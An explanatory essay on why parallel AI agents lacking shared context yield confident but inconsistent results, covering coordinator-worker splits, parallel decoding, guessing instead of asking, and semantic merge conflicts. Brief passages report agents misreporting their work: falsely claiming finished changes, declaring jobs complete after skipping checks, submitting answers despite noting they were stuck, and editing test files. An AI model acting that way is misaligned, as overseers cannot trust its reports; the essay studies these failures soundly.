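# Why parallel AI agents produce confident but wrong output when they lack shared context

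## How a job is split among agents, and what each worker cannot see

An agent is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, working in a loop. It reads its instructions, takes an action with a tool (such as searching the web, editing a file or running a test), reads the result and picks the next action. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) gives nearly the same definition. Context is everything the model can read when it produces its next output: the instructions, the messages so far, the files it has opened and the record of its own earlier steps. The agent has no other information except the general knowledge its model learned in training. A decision made in another conversation therefore doesn't affect what the agent does unless it is added to the agent's context.

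A multi-agent system divides a job among several agents, each with its own context. The coordinator (also called an orchestrator or lead agent) is the agent or program that divides the job, instructs the other agents and combines their results. A worker (or subagent) is an agent that gets one part of the job. If workers edit separate copies of the same files, someone also has to merge the changes into one version. Programmers do this with standard software that compares lines of text and reports a conflict when two changes touch the same lines.

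Workers often run at the same time, and they cannot see each other's decisions unless someone has built a channel between them. Each result may look right on its own but contradict, duplicate or break another.

### One job, step by step

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces one such job from start to finish. The coding agent Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line program for processing biological sequences. It had the documentation and a copy of the original program that it could run.

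The coordinator first tried the original and wrote the code that every command would need, such as a reader for sequence files. Then it divided 22 commands among 20 workers. It assigned each worker particular source files, described the shared interface, and told the worker to implement its commands and compare their output with the original's. All 20 workers started within 11 seconds of each other, 17.5 minutes into the run. By minute 27, two had returned a report. The coordinator kept waiting for the rest because it assumed a worker could run for two hours, but the deadline cut off the other 18. It never reached the last step, combining and testing the work. The program compiled without errors, but the worker responsible for the command `seq` had never written it, and the official test of that command returned "unrecognized command". The program passed 92 of 440 tests.

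This job failed more because of bad timing than missing context, but it shows how much depends on the coordinator's instruction and the worker's reply. Each passes on only part of what the sender knows. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation of a toolkit for building agents, a worker normally starts with a fresh conversation. It can read its own standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools, usually a file of general notes on the project, and the coordinator's prompt. It can't read the coordinator's conversation with the user or the results of the coordinator's searches. Only the worker's final message returns to the coordinator, so anything the worker tried, rejected or noticed is lost unless that message includes it. The coordinator may then shorten the message before a person reads it.

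The coordinator has to put everything about the job that matters for a worker's part into one prompt. Anthropic found that each worker in its research system needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. In the June 2025 version, the coordinator could not correct a worker mid-run, and the workers could not coordinate with each other. Anthropic's current toolkit lets developers give a worker a tool for messaging other named agents, so isolation is a default they can change.

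If the coordinator leaves out a component when it divides the job, no worker builds it. Li and colleagues observed another Kimi Code run in which the coordinator assigned five workers the parsers, utilities, documentation, example environments and mock client of a software package, but assigned the core module to no one. One worker reported that missing classes prevented a full test. The package passed none of the official tests.

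### Why split a job at all

The obvious reason to split a job among agents is speed. If the parts don't depend on each other, agents can work on them at the same time, and the job takes only as long as its slowest part. In practice, splitting often saves no time. Li and colleagues gave 354 programming tasks to three coding agents (Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code), once with workers allowed and once without. Allowing workers increased the mean run time in 14 of 15 comparisons, and raised the use of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, to between 1.41 and 3.31 times that of a single agent. Of the 366 cases that an agent solved both ways, the run with workers was faster in 102. Some of those savings were large. In one job, eight workers handled delivery files and checks while the coordinator wrote the core algorithm, and the time fell from 734 to 468 seconds. On the benchmark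 with the largest jobs, splitting also raised the share of passed tests for all three agents, though by 6 percentage points at most.

Limited context is a better reason to split a job. Some models now accept a million tokens, but their accuracy can fall long before they reach that limit. *PARSER* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions whose answers require facts from several passages of a long document. The small model Qwen3.5-4B, reading everything at once, answered 76% correctly at 7,000 tokens and 34% at 896,000. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro dropped from 78% to 62.5%. With its reasoning effort at the maximum, it lost only about three points, so the problem is worse for some models than others.

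Their own system, PARSER, cuts the document into chunks and gives each chunk to a worker. The coordinator never reads the document; it sends questions to all workers at once, collects what they find, and asks again. With the same small Qwen model as coordinator, trained for this role, PARSER averaged 84.6% across all lengths. At the longest setting it took 78 seconds per question, against 876 for a system that reads the chunks one after another, although the speedup fell to 1.7 times when 16 requests ran at once. The results differ from those of the coding agents because a worker can look for a birth date on page 40 without knowing what is on page 900, while most programming work can't be separated this way.

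Splitting a job also lets several workers follow different leads, where a single agent would follow one and might fill its context window. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the main benefit of parallel work as "thoroughness, not speed", and puts token use at 3 to 10 times that of a single agent on an equivalent task.

### The bird and the background

An example in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (June 2025), by Walden Yan, a co-founder of the coding-agent company Cognition, which sells Devin, separates two faults that are easy to confuse. Yan imagines a coordinator that has to build a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. The coordinator asks one worker for a moving background with green pipes and hit boxes (the zones that register a collision), and another for a bird that moves up and down.

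In the first version, each worker knows only its own subtask. The first worker misreads its subtask and builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros. The second builds a bird that doesn't look like part of a game and moves nothing like the original. A third agent has to combine the two.

Yan doubts that copying the original task into each worker's instructions is enough to fix the problem. In real use, the task has usually grown out of a long exchange with the user, and the coordinator has opened files and run tools before deciding how to divide the work. Any detail from that history might change what a subtask means. His first principle is therefore "Share context, and share full agent traces, not just individual messages", where a trace is the complete record of an agent's steps. Claude Code now offers something close to this, a worker called a fork, which starts with a copy of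 the conversation so far.

In the second version the workers have that fuller context, but the game still comes out wrong because the bird and the background have completely different visual styles. No worker misread the task this time. The task left the style open, as tasks do, so each worker chose one while drawing, without being able to see the other's choice. A choice that a worker makes without stating it is an implicit decision. Yan's second principle is "Actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions carry bad results".

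Copying more context beforehand can't fix the second version, because a copy holds only what existed when it was made. Two forks start out identical and diverge from their first actions. In a later interview, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, Yan describes the same problem in code, where workers with full context still clash in style and interfaces, or write the same function twice. In 2025 he recommended a single agent that does the parts in sequence, with a second model to compress the history of very long jobs. By April 2026, in *Multi-Agents*, he had softened this to systems in which several agents contribute but only one writes (Yan, 2026).

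Yan's example explains how a mismatch can arise, but it would take experiments to show how often one does. He did not run a trial or count failures, and he concedes that the story may seem contrived. His company was also selling an agent built on the design he recommends.

### Three things a worker may lack

The two versions of the game show two kinds of missing context, and real runs add one more.

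A worker may not know the purpose of the job, meaning what the user wants and what the finished whole has to do. The Mario background is a case of this. Li and colleagues found a drier one, in which a software package had to make certain names available to other programs. The worker in charge of the package file never learned of that requirement and returned the file unchanged. (The package passed its tests anyway.)

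A worker may not know what the other workers have decided. In one of the coding runs, a worker wrote a function that returns a file's permissions as an integer, while the worker writing the tests expected text such as "755". Either format would have been fine if both workers had used it. The first test run on the combined package had nine failures, and the coordinator had to reconcile the function with the tests.

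A worker may also not know what other workers have found. PARSER's failed answer to the question "Who is the husband of Princess Elene of Georgia?" is an example. In the first round, a worker established that Elene was a daughter of King Heraclius II. In the second, the coordinator asked all workers for her husband without passing that fact on. One worker had a passage about Grand Duchess Elena of Russia, mistook her for the princess, and answered Prince Nicholas of Greece and Denmark. Another returned a passage that pointed to the right man, Prince Archil of Imereti, but it referred to "Helene" and the answer had to be inferred. The coordinator chose Prince Nicholas, the shorter and more direct answer. Li and colleagues attribute the error to isolation on both sides, since the worker could not see the coordinator's reasoning and the coordinator could not check the worker's source. They call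 such failures occasional; in other runs the coordinator asked again and resolved the conflict.

The distinction matters because the remedies come at different times. Before work starts, a coordinator can write down the purpose and settle some decisions it foresees. Findings emerge only during the work, so they have to be shared then. Yan lists this among the problems still unsolved in April 2026: by default, today's models don't pass along a discovery that should change other workers' work, and coordinators tend to act as if their workers already had the same information they do.

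Li and colleagues read through 1,062 runs with workers and labelled 804 coordination faults. They classified only 75 of these, about 9%, as faults in context management, and only 5 as missing agreements on interfaces. The largest group, a third of the total, consists of agents disturbing each other's files or working environment, mostly by overwriting. In one run, a worker replaced a program file that the coordinator had already written and built, using a different layout. The study classifies this as a shared-state fault, but it could equally be described as a decision the worker did not know about. On that reading, the share of faults caused by missing context is well above 9%, and the study is weaker evidence against Yan's argument than its categories suggest.

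### Which parts can be separated

Workers don't need to see each other's work if their parts are independent. Two friends can phone two restaurants about opening hours without talking to each other first. Parts overlap when two workers may touch the same thing. If two people shop for one dinner from the same undivided list, both may come home with bread. One part depends on another when it needs the other's result or choice. If one person books the train while another books the hotel, someone has to settle the date.

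Anthropic uses much the same criterion. In its example, one agent can safely research market trends in Asia while another researches those in Europe. Separate agents can also work on two components of a program if a precise contract defines how the components connect. But one agent should plan, write and test a given feature, because each phase depends on what the agent learned in the earlier ones.

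Even the Asia and Europe split can fail if the user wants both reports in one table. Both workers must then use the same currency and year, and exactly one of them must cover Turkey. Subtasks that are independent while the workers do them can become dependent when the coordinator combines the results, and neither worker can tell this from its own subtask.

The combined work can be wrong even when every part looks finished and no program stops. A worker usually tests or reviews only its own part, and it relies on the same understanding it used to produce that part. The merging software compares lines, so it accepts two changes that conflict in meaning but are in different places. The coordinator then reads a few short messages that all report success. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) describes code changes that pass all their separate tests and merge cleanly but fail when combined. *CooperBench*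 (2026) adds that an agent can mislead its partner by confidently claiming to have finished a change that isn't there.

Only a joint check, meaning a test or review of the combined result, compares one worker's choices with another's. Such a check revealed the nine failures over "755", but it can only reveal problems in the parts it covers. In another Kimi Code run, four workers wrote separate modules of one program, and the coordinator tested the assembled program's normal output and exit codes. The coordinator skipped the error messages, although it had information that the new program simplified them, and declared the job complete.

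## Words translated in parallel: why every part can be likely and the whole wrong

The smallest case of the problem is two words chosen at the same time. In 2017 the best translation models wrote a sentence one word at a time, basing each word on the ones before it. That made them accurate but slow. Gu, Bradbury and colleagues (2017), in *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, built a model that produces all the words of a sentence at once, which cut the waiting time to about a tenth.

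In an example from Gu and colleagues, "Thank you" can be translated into German as "Danke schön" or "Vielen Dank" (or just "Danke", which the arithmetic below leaves out). A model that picks the first and second words separately can also produce "Danke Dank" or "Vielen schön", which are not correct German. Gu and colleagues compare such a model to a panel of translators who each supply one word without knowing which words the others have picked.

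### Two likely words, one wrong phrase

Suppose the two correct phrases, "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank", are equally probable, as in *Non-Autoregressive Machine Translation* (2022). The first word is then "Danke" half the time and "Vielen" half the time, and the second is "schön" half the time and "Dank" half the time. If the model chooses each word separately, each of the four combinations has a probability of ½ × ½ = ¼. Two of the four are wrong, so the model writes a wrong phrase half the time. Checking the words one at a time won't reveal the error, because "Danke" and "Dank" are each as likely in the wrong phrase "Danke Dank" as in the correct ones.

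The probability that a and b occur together, P(a, b), equals P(a) × P(b | a), where P(b | a) is the probability of b once a has occurred. A model that chooses the words separately uses P(a) × P(b) instead, which gives the same result only if the probability of b doesn't depend on a. Here "Dank" has a probability of one half overall, but zero after "Danke".

Always taking the most likely word doesn't solve the problem either. It would help with "Thank you" if one phrase were more common, since both words would then come from that phrase. But *ParallelBench* (Kang, Galim et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that writes "New City" where "New York" or "Mexico City" would be right. This can happen if, to use invented numbers, "New York" has a probability of 40%, and "Mexico City" and "Kansas City" have 30% each. The most likely first word is then "New", at 40%, and the most likely second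 word is "City", at 60%, so the model writes "New City", a phrase with a probability of zero.

### Filling several blanks at once

Kang and colleagues study diffusion language models, a newer type of model that starts with a row of blanks and can fill several in each step. Words filled in during the same step can't depend on each other. The more blanks the model fills per step, the faster it finishes.

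Even a perfectly trained model of this kind must miss the true probabilities by some minimum amount, which depends on how closely the words are tied together. When the model fills all blanks in one step, this minimum error is the sum of the uncertainty of each word taken alone, minus the uncertainty of the whole phrase. Uncertainty is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In "Thank you", each word alone has one bit of uncertainty and the whole phrase also has one bit, so the minimum error is two minus one, or one bit. Kang and colleagues extend this result to several steps. They prove that the smallest achievable error never rises as the number of steps grows, and that it reaches zero when the model fills one blank at a time.

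They then applied this to simple list tasks. Copying a list, or replacing the item at a given position, has a minimum error of zero because the input determines every word of the output. Shuffling is harder because an item placed in one position can't appear in another. A model that fills all positions of a four-item list at once produces a valid shuffle 9% of the time. Filling two at a time raises this to 38%, and filling one at a time always works. With ten items, the success rate falls to 0.04% for filling all positions at once and 25% for filling two at a time.

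Suppose a model must replace one randomly chosen item in a five-item list, deciding all five positions at once. Each position has a 20% chance of changing, so the most likely choice for each is to stay the same. A model that makes the most likely choice everywhere returns the original list. If it instead draws each choice independently according to these probabilities, it replaces exactly one item 41% of the time. For long lists, the figure is about 37%. Parallel workers can leave a task undone for the same reason. If the task belongs to one of five workers, each can reasonably think it probably belongs to someone else.

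Filling a blank only when the model gives some word a probability above a threshold prevents some of these errors, but not all. It works for shuffling, because no item is likely in any position while several remain, so the model fills one blank at a time. It can fail for the random replacement, where each item has an 80% chance of staying the same. If the threshold is below 80%, the model fills all five blanks at once and again replaces nothing. High confidence in each part is a poor guide to whether the parts depend on each other.

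The experiments matched the arithmetic. After Kang and colleagues trained an open diffusion model, LLaDA 1.5, on these tasks, it got nearly all of them right when it filled one blank at a time. When it filled several at once, it could still replace the item at a given position, but it became less accurate at shuffling and random replacement. Mercury, a commercial diffusion model, reversed lists of up to 20 names almost perfectly but failed at shuffling more often as the lists grew, even though any order counts as a shuffle. Ordinary language models did better at shuffling than at reversing. The effect also appears in prose. LLaDA's grammar suffered least when it paraphrased an existing text and most when it had to build a sentence from unrelated words, where each word depends heavily on the others.

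LLaDA made fewer errors when it wrote out its reasoning before the answer, but it needed eight times as many output tokens, which defeats the purpose of working in parallel. Two methods that let the model revise words it already filled in did not improve results on the list tasks, though other researchers have had more success by training models to revise. The tests used short outputs and models from 2025. Better models will make fewer avoidable mistakes, but they can't get below the minimum error without letting some words depend on others.

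### From words to workers

A worker's implicit decisions are in the same position as the two German words. Take a decision with two reasonable options, such as whether a file stores dates with the day or the month first. If each worker picks the usual option with probability p, independently of the others, then n workers all agree with probability

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance that everyone picks the usual option, and the second is the chance that everyone picks the other one. The "Thank you" example has n = 2 and p = ½.

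With p = 0.9, two workers agree on a single decision 82% of the time. Most jobs contain many such decisions, and the chance that the two agree on all of ten independent ones is 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%. For five workers it is about 0.5%. Even with p = 0.99, five workers agree on all ten only 61% of the time.

The value 0.9 is only an illustration, since nobody has measured p for real workers. The formula assumes that every worker faces every decision and that any disagreement does harm. These assumptions often overstate the risk in real jobs, because many choices concern only one worker, and two workers can usually name the variables inside their own files differently without breaking anything. Agreement is less likely when a decision has more than two options, but only slightly if one option is much more common than the rest.

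The assumption of independence matters most, because copies of one model often make the same choices. Suppose that half the time a shared habit makes two workers choose alike, and otherwise they choose separately. They then agree on one decision 91% of the time instead of 82%, and on all ten decisions 39% of the time instead of 14%. The shared choice may still be wrong, however, and comparing the workers' results won't reveal the error.

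Different instructions can have the opposite effect. If one worker handles American sales records and another handles German ones, each may pick its own country's date format with probability 0.9. They then agree only 18% of the time, compared with 50% if both had chosen between the two formats at random. Something similar may explain the clash over file permissions in the earlier coding run. An integer is a natural choice for a function that reads permissions from the operating system, while a person writing a test would naturally write "755".

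When the instructions state a decision, p becomes 1 for every worker that follows them, so that decision no longer lowers the chance of agreement. This helps even if the coordinator foresees only some of the decisions. In the original example, settling five of the ten decisions in advance raises the two workers' chance of full agreement from 14% to 37%.

### Why workers guess instead of asking

A worker could also stop and ask about a gap in its instructions, but language models tend to fill the gap with a likely guess. They produce guesses and remembered facts by the same process, one word after another, so a guess reads as fluently as a fact.

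Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured this with research agents, which search the web and write long answers with citations. They removed details such as the place, the period or the technical terms from research questions, and graded the answers against the original questions. On one set of questions with all such details removed, GPT-5.4 with search tools asked for clarification in 18% of runs, stated an assumption in 8%, and answered as though nothing was missing in the other 74%. Its score for covering what the user wanted fell by 65%. But on two other sets, the share of its citations that supported its claims hardly changed (71% before, 69% after).

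One of their questions asked about an inhaled drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the mention of surgery was removed, another agent, DR Tulu, wrote mainly about patients who cough up blood, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. Such an answer could be well sourced and still be of little use to a surgeon. Sometimes the guess works. Removing "moderate-to-severe" from a question about a skin disease did not hurt the answer, because it covered severe cases anyway. When a question lacked details, more of the agents' search terms appeared neither in the question nor in anything they had already searched for or read. Those terms probably came from training, which suggests that the guesses did too.

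In three of four comparisons, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers that didn't acknowledge a gap. The answers with stated assumptions may have had the worst gaps, so this result doesn't show that stating assumptions does harm.

Models can sometimes recognise that a question is ambiguous and still not ask what it means. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, they typically did so more than 95% of the time, and no model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones. The recognition rates are weaker evidence than they appear, because many models also called clear questions ambiguous. The models are also fairly old, and include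 GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. Adding background documents made the models even less likely to ask, although they can't learn what the user meant from a document. This matters for agents because they usually have plenty to read.

In programming, a wrong guess can make the whole task fail. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several necessary facts in each of 300 software and database tasks. The agent could ask a simulated human for them. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the facts from the start, and 39% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. GPT-5.4's success rate on the software tasks fell from 67% to 1%. The GPT models usually didn't notice that anything was missing, so they worked from wrong assumptions. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted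 an answer anyway.

These drops are larger than guessing would cause in ordinary work, because Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never solve without asking. The researchers also show that agents notice many gaps only after they start work. Claude's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description. A coordinator that invites questions only before the work starts would therefore miss most of the gaps.

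Agents do much better when they ask questions. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) based 100 tasks on real freelance software jobs and told agents to question a simulated client before writing code. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without contacting the client, 49% after asking questions, and 75% when given the complete requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, completed 67% after asking questions. Agents still misstated 3 to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model.

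The instruction to ask made a difference. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), coding agents using an earlier generation of models didn't ask questions unless the prompt told them to. Even then, only two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4, were good at telling complete instructions from incomplete ones.

In the dialogues that *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) examines, people who heard an ambiguous reference usually acted on their own interpretation instead of asking, while language models sometimes asked. Even so, the way developers train and test models strengthens their tendency to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most tests reward guessing. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", a guess with a 10% chance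 of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing. If a wrong answer lost a point, guessing would raise the expected score only when the chance of being right was above 50%. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of existing tests, since adding a few new tests for invented facts would leave the incentive in place. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human ratings add to this incentive, because the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident ones to hedged ones.

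A training experiment by Trinh and colleagues supports this explanation. They rewarded a mid-sized model, Qwen3 32B, for each question that addressed a real gap and gave it a smaller penalty for each irrelevant or repeated question. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks alone also improved its questions on software tasks, so it seems to have learned something more general than which facts are usually missing from databases.

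Most of this research concerns things that a user failed to mention. A worker in a parallel job may also be missing a decision that another worker made a minute ago. Its instructions may be clear, and nothing in its context shows that anything is missing. Even a model trained to ask good questions might not think to ask about that decision, and in many systems it would have nobody to ask.

### Letting one choice depend on another

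Writing the words in sequence prevents this problem. A model that can read the "Danke" it has already written will give "Dank" a probability of almost zero as the next word. Yan's advice to use a single agent applies the same idea to whole jobs. In both cases, the drawback is that each step has to wait for the one before it.

Gu and colleagues wanted to keep the speed, so they looked for ways to make separate choices fit together. Their model first predicts how many German words each English word will produce, and every position then uses this shared plan. For "Thank you." the plan might be two words for "Thank", none for "you" and one symbol for the full stop. This prevents many clashes, but not the original one, because "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank" both fit the plan. A coordinator's plan for parallel agents can also leave room for choices that clash.

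Gu and colleagues dealt with the remaining clashes by changing the training data. They had an ordinary model, which writes one word at a time, translate the training sentences, then trained the parallel model on those translations instead of the originals. The ordinary model always translates "Thank you" the same way, so the parallel model has only one phrase to learn. The translations in the training data were somewhat worse but more consistent. Programmers make a similar trade when they adopt an imperfect style guide to keep their code consistent.

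They also used a joint check, in which the parallel model draws several plans and writes a translation for each, and the ordinary model picks the best. The ordinary model writes slowly, but it can score all the words of a finished sentence at once, so with enough computing power the whole procedure takes about twice as long as writing a single parallel translation. The parallel model came within 2 points of the ordinary one on BLEU, a 100-point scale that compares a translation with human ones.

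Another approach lets parallel threads read each other's text as they write. In *Group Think* (2025), several threads of one model reason at the same time, and each new word can depend on every earlier word in all the threads. Language models normally cache their calculations for earlier words to avoid repeating them, and threads that share such a cache can read each other's words without sending messages. If one thread writes that it will store dates with the day first, the others can take this into account from their next word on. Two threads may still make conflicting choices in the same step, but both can detect the conflict one word later and change course.

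This only works for threads that run in step on the same model. Agents that spend minutes editing files and running tests normally have separate caches, so they can't share decisions this way.

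## Two code changes that pass their own tests and fail together

Software gets far more automatic checking than a translated phrase, but two workers' changes can each pass every check and still break the program when they are merged.

Xia, Wu and Park study such failures in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, using a set of test tasks called STALE. Their opening example is a small service that keeps prices in a database.

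### A cache and an update that bypasses it

Both workers start from the same program, which reads every price from the database and writes every change to it. Worker A adds a cache, a copy of the prices already read, which the program keeps in memory so that it doesn't have to query the database again. Worker B can't see this change. It adds a function that changes many prices at once. The merged program looks like this, with longer variable names than in the original:

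```python
cache = {}                            # worker A

def get_price(product):               # changed by worker A
    if product not in cache:
        cache[product] = db[product]
    return cache[product]

def update_price(product, price):     # changed by worker A
    db[product] = price
    cache.pop(product, None)

def bulk_update(prices):              # worker B
    db.update(prices)
```

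`get_price` checks whether the product's price is in the cache. If not, it copies the price from the database into the cache. Then it returns the cached price. After the first read, the program won't look in the database for that product again unless something deletes the cached copy. Worker A therefore made `update_price` delete the cached copy in its last line, after writing the new price to the database.

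The single line in `bulk_update` writes a list of new prices to the database. This was enough in worker B's copy of the program, because `get_price` still read from the database every time.

Suppose a product costs 100. Someone reads its price, and the program stores 100 in the cache. `bulk_update` then sets the price to 80 in the database. The next read still returns 100 from the cache, as does every later read until someone changes that product through `update_price` or restarts the program. If nobody had read the price before the bulk update, the next read would have returned 80, so the fault depends on the order of events.

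One more line in `bulk_update`, deleting the cached copies, would fix the program. Worker B had no reason to write it, and the line would have crashed in B's copy, which had no cache. Worker A couldn't write it either, because A's copy had no `bulk_update`. Worker A had created a rule that anything that changes a price must also delete the cached copy, but never stated it. Worker B relied on stale information, namely the program as it was before A changed it. (Programs that share a database can make the same mistake with a single record.)

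### Conflicts in the text and conflicts in the meaning

The bypassed cache is a semantic conflict, where two changes merge cleanly but give wrong behaviour together. If both workers had edited the same line in different ways, Git, the most widely used merging software, would have reported a textual conflict. Horwitz and colleagues defined semantic conflicts in 1989, long before coding agents. Under their definition, two sets of changes conflict if the merged program doesn't meet the specifications that each set was meant to meet.

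Some semantic conflicts stop the program. In another STALE task, one change renames `phone2numeric`, a function that turns the letters in a phone number into digits. Meanwhile, an agent writes a new function that removes spaces and hyphens from the number and then calls `phone2numeric`. When the merged program reaches that call, Python stops with an error message that suggests the new name. The program also fails when one worker adds a required argument to a function and another calls it without that argument. These faults are easy to diagnose, but they can stay hidden until the program reaches the call, because Python doesn't look up a function's name before then.

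With the cache bypassed, the program keeps running and returns an ordinary-looking number, so only someone who knows the price should be 80 can tell that it is wrong.

Human programmers produce silent faults of this kind too. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (Da Silva, Borba and colleagues, 2023) gives an example based on a real merge in jsoup, a Java library. A function for cleaning up text made two separate calls that each removed extra spaces. Two developers noticed the duplication, and each deleted a different call. The changes merged without conflict, but the merged program no longer removed extra spaces. Both developers understood the code's purpose and made a sensible change, but neither knew what the other had decided.

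### What each check can detect

| Check | What it examines | Detects the call to a renamed function? | Detects the outdated price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Whether each file follows the grammar of the language | No | No |
| Type check of one worker's copy | Whether calls match definitions in that copy | No | No |
| Own tests | How one worker's copy behaves | No | No |
| Merge | Whether the workers changed the same lines | No | No |
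| Type check of the merged code | Whether calls match definitions across both changes | Yes | No |
| Joint tests | How the merged code behaves | If a test makes the call | If a test reads a price, changes it in bulk and reads it again |

A type check tests whether each use of a function matches its definition in name, number of arguments, and the kinds of value that go in and come out. The Java compiler does this before a program can run, but in Python it requires a separate, optional tool. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) classifies faults that appear at this stage as build conflicts, a separate layer between textual and semantic conflicts. No type check can find the outdated price, because 100 and 80 are both numbers.

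To merge two copies, Git finds their last common version and works out what each side has changed since. This check took a median of 0.02 seconds in the records of Subramanian, Xu and Karthik (2026), but it establishes very little. Their paper, *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents*, proposes a sequence of checks, from text to build to tests to a full specification, in which passing one never counts as passing the next.

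Giving the workers different files doesn't even guarantee a clean merge. In a sample of 715 pairs of agent-written changes, Subramanian and colleagues found 167 textual conflicts, and in 79 of them the two agents had edited no files in common. One branch often contained earlier changes that the other lacked, and Git compares everything that has changed since the branches' common version, including those earlier changes.

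A worker's own tests are also limited because the worker usually decides what to test and when to stop. Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, had agents rebuild existing programs without access to the final tests. On one hard task, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent declared the job complete when its program passed 47% of those tests. When also told to try out the original program thoroughly before writing code, it reached 75%. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88% without that instruction. More thorough testing like this improves each worker's part, but it can't cover a function that exists only in another worker's copy.

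Joint tests can find the outdated price, but rerunning both workers' tests on the merged program may not be enough. Worker A's tests would naturally change prices through `update_price`, which clears the cache. Worker B's test might change a price in bulk and then read it, which gives the right answer if the cache is empty. To catch the error, a test has to read the price both before and after the bulk update. Neither worker had a reason to write that test, because A's copy had no bulk update and B's copy had no cache for the first read to fill.

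In seven of the coordination faults that Li and colleagues labelled, agents merged further work after the coordinator had verified the program.

### Counting only the failures that the combination causes

When a test fails on merged code, one of the changes may have caused the failure by itself. Xia and colleagues therefore run the same tests on each change alone and on the two together. If F(A) is the set of tests that fail with change A alone, F(B) the set that fail with change B alone, and F(AB) the set that fail after the merge, their measure is the number of tests in

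F(AB) \ (F(A) ∪ F(B))

which means the tests that fail after the merge but not with either change alone. In the jsoup example, a test for extra spaces passes with either deletion and fails with both, so it counts as one. If a second test already failed with one of the deletions, it wouldn't count. The number measures failing tests, not defects, because one defect can make several tests fail. It also depends on which tests exist. If no test covers the broken behaviour, the measure is zero.

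The researchers use the measure to compare agents that know different amounts. A blind agent works without seeing the other change. An informed agent starts after the other change is finished and can read it. A third kind of agent gets only a short message describing the change. The difference between blind and informed agents shows how many failures perfect information could prevent.

STALE has three groups of tasks. In the synthetic group, the researchers added four small functions to Django, a framework for building websites in Python, and asked an agent to write code that calls them. A prepared change renamed some of these functions, gave them a new required argument or changed the type of value they returned. For the constructed group, the researchers made the same kinds of change to 12 functions already in Django. The third group consists of pairs of real pull requests, which are changes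 that programmers submit for review before a project accepts them.

### Near-certain failure on built tasks

In the synthetic tasks with renames and added arguments, blind agents had as many failures as there were changed functions in every run, while informed agents had none. When the change affected the return type, informed agents averaged 0.13 failures per run, so agents can read about a change and still handle it wrongly.

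The blind agents' code was almost certain to fail, because the tasks left them little choice but to call the changed functions, and the old way of calling them no longer worked. In open-ended work, an agent might not use the changed function at all.

The constructed tasks show that the same failure occurs with real functions. In 105 of 108 runs, GPT-5.5 wrote code that passed its own tests, merged cleanly and then failed after the merge. This happened with all 12 functions. Here too, the researchers chose changes that would break any code written for the old version.

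All these tasks change how other code must call a function or use its result. In the bypassed cache example, by contrast, every existing function keeps its name, arguments and return type. Running the affected code after the merge would expose most of the failures counted in the 97%, so that figure provides little evidence about silent faults.

### One failure in 834 runs, and a grading error

The results for real pull requests were very different. Xia and colleagues took 685 accepted changes to Django and formed 4,262 pairs that edited at least one file in common. They kept the 417 pairs that merged cleanly and could start from the same version of Django. In a batch they examined more closely, textual conflicts ruled out about a third of the pairs. Agents then redid each task from its description, without seeing the human solution. Only one of 834 runs on these pairs showed a failure caused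 by combining the two changes.

At first the number looked larger, for two reasons. Some agents had edited the test files, which could prevent the official tests from running properly. The researchers had also run only its own task's tests on each separate change, but both tasks' tests on the merged code. If change B broke one of A's tests by itself, the failure showed up only after the merge and looked like a conflict between the two changes. When the researchers discarded the agents' test edits and ran both sets every time, nearly all the apparent conflicts disappeared.

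The correction may exclude too much. A test of a new function fails on the other worker's change alone because that change doesn't include the function. The test that reveals the outdated price calls `bulk_update`, so it fails on worker A's change alone, and the formula excludes it. In the constructed tasks, the researchers evidently required only that the agent's own code pass alone. For the pull requests, they describe running the combined tests on each change separately and excluding whatever failed. If they did exactly that, they may have excluded some real conflicts along with the false ones. A pair also counts only if both agents solved their own tasks, and the paper doesn't report how many of the 834 runs met that condition.

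Conflicts are still likely to be rare in this group. The human solutions also passed the tests when combined, probably because developers and reviewers had already made them compatible. For example, one pull request changed the arguments of a function that another pull request called, but it only added to what the function accepted, so the existing calls still worked. An agent given one of these tasks is unlikely to need a change that breaks the other.

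### How often it happens in everyday work

None of these figures shows how often semantic conflicts occur among agents in everyday work. The researchers built the conflicts into the synthetic and constructed tasks, and review had probably removed them from the pull requests. A realistic estimate would need records of agents' parallel work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

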